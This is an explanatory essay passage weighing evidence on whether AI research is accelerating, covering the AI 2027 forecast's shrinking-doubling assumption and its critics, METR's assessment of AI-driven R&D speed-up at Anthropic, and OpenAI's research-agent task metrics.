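A total's growth rate can also rise when each of its parts grows at a constant rate. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If a company growing 3.5-fold a year starts with 90% of the revenue and one growing tenfold has the rest, their combined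 revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. This is a small example of Hanson's sum of exponentials, and the acceleration stops once the faster company has nearly all the revenue.

### AI 2027 and the shrinking doublings

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own research within a few years. One version of the forecast behind it assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next two take 3.6 and 3.24 months, and infinitely many doublings take a total of 4/0.1 = 40 months. This corresponds to a B of about 0.15 in the hyperbolic equation.

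The starting horizon doesn't appear in that sum, and it has little effect even on when the model reaches a large finite horizon, such as 2,000 hours (about a year of human work).

| Starting horizon | Months to 2,000 hours, every doubling 4 months | Months to 2,000 hours, each doubling 10% shorter | Months to infinity, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 91 | 36 | 40 |
| 1 minute | 67 | 33 | 40 |
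| 1 hour | 44 | 27 | 40 |
| 8 hours | 32 | 23 | 40 |

In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised the forecast for this insensitivity. If an AI that can manage one second of work and an AI that can manage an hour reach the goal within nine months of each other, the forecast depends mostly on the assumed shortening and hardly at all on the measured horizon. Changing the assumed shortening from 10% to 5% would make the horizon become infinite in 80 months instead of 40, and changing it to 20% would make that happen in 20 months.

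The forecasters replied with reasons to expect later doublings to be easier. An AI that can carry out a month-long project may need few new skills for a two-month one. And if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon has no upper limit, so an infinite value isn't absurd in itself. The forecasters corrected parts of the model, then replaced it with one that gave later dates.

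Part of the insensitivity comes from changing the starting horizon while keeping the first doubling at four months. If the same law had held in the past, an AI with a lower horizon would also have been improving more slowly. Ten doublings earlier, when the horizon was about a thousandth as long, a doubling would have taken 11.5 months and the horizon would have been 115 months from becoming infinite, so the starting point would matter a great deal. But this defence requires evidence that doublings were already shortening at the assumed rate, and METR's data don't settle whether they were. The horizon doubled about six times in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Six equal doublings of 4.9 months would match that, while six that shrank from 6.8 months to 4 would take 32 months, which is close enough to be plausible.

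In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post pointed out that the AI 2027 curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. The commenter doubted that any model would reach four hours by then. According to Naam, METR's chart reached four hours in early 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If that figure is right, the curve was only a few months too early. But METR added its warning about values above 16 hours on the same day it added that model, so this is one of METR's least certain results.

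### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

A shortening doubling time would be much stronger evidence of feedback if other evidence showed that AI was causing it. In September 2026, Cunningham and others judged that the loops by which AI speeds up AI development were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. AI can speed up research without crossing that threshold, for instance if a new assistant doubles researchers' speed once.

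The most detailed evidence since then is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal test scores and data on computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, which would mean that AI assistance alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

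If progress starts with four-month doublings, its pace would take 20 months to double under the AI 2027 rule. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled within a year, which would be faster than the rule predicts if it continued. But this has happened only once, and the estimated speedup depends on the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The baseline may also be too low, since METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

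The scores might also reflect one unusually good model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that one can argue for a single jump at Mythos based on released models alone, but says the unreleased models rule that out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots the data and finds that they fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. That would still be an acceleration, though a smaller one than METR's headline figure.

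nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have gained from large-scale training of reasoning models about a year later than OpenAI did. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because they weren't good enough then. METR itself thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. A second speed-up at Anthropic, with no new training method or surge in spending to explain it, would be good evidence for feedback. A steady pace from now on would favour nostalgebraist's explanation.

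Spending is another rival explanation. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training computation, because companies also spend on staff, data and experiments. Even a steady trend in time horizons depends heavily on spending. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in horizons and additional computation for the rest.

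Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement, saying the details could help other developers go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Staff surveys are much weaker evidence than test scores. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that, in informal polls, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. The company as a whole was progressing only about twice as fast. People may overestimate their gains, and the work that AI speeds up may not have been what was limiting research. In May 2026 METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for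 its small sample and question framing, and cited earlier research showing that accurate answers of this kind are hard to get.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. If we assign each group a middling task length and fit a METR-style curve to the two points for each month, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These horizons are rough, especially the 80% ones, which are much shorter than the tasks used. But the same results can look like rapid growth or near stagnation, depending on how reliable we require the AI to be.

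Naam, who emphasises 80% reliability, also gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI after allowing for impossible or ambiguous tasks, and nine minutes for Google. He calculates that extrapolations from tests are 33 to 41 times too high for such work. This is good evidence that time horizons measured in tests don't apply directly to work in a laboratory, but weaker evidence about acceleration, because researchers choose which tasks to give AI and may give it harder ones as it improves.

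OpenAI's agents are also doing far more work without an equally large rise in measured progress. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the agents' daily work per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. Progress on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% more than Epoch's estimate of 14 since late 2024. Some of the benefit may appear only in later models, but OpenAI's researchers said the main ideas behind its recent models still came mostly from people.

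For its November update, METR tested AI on this kind of work by asking models to design new evaluations. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.
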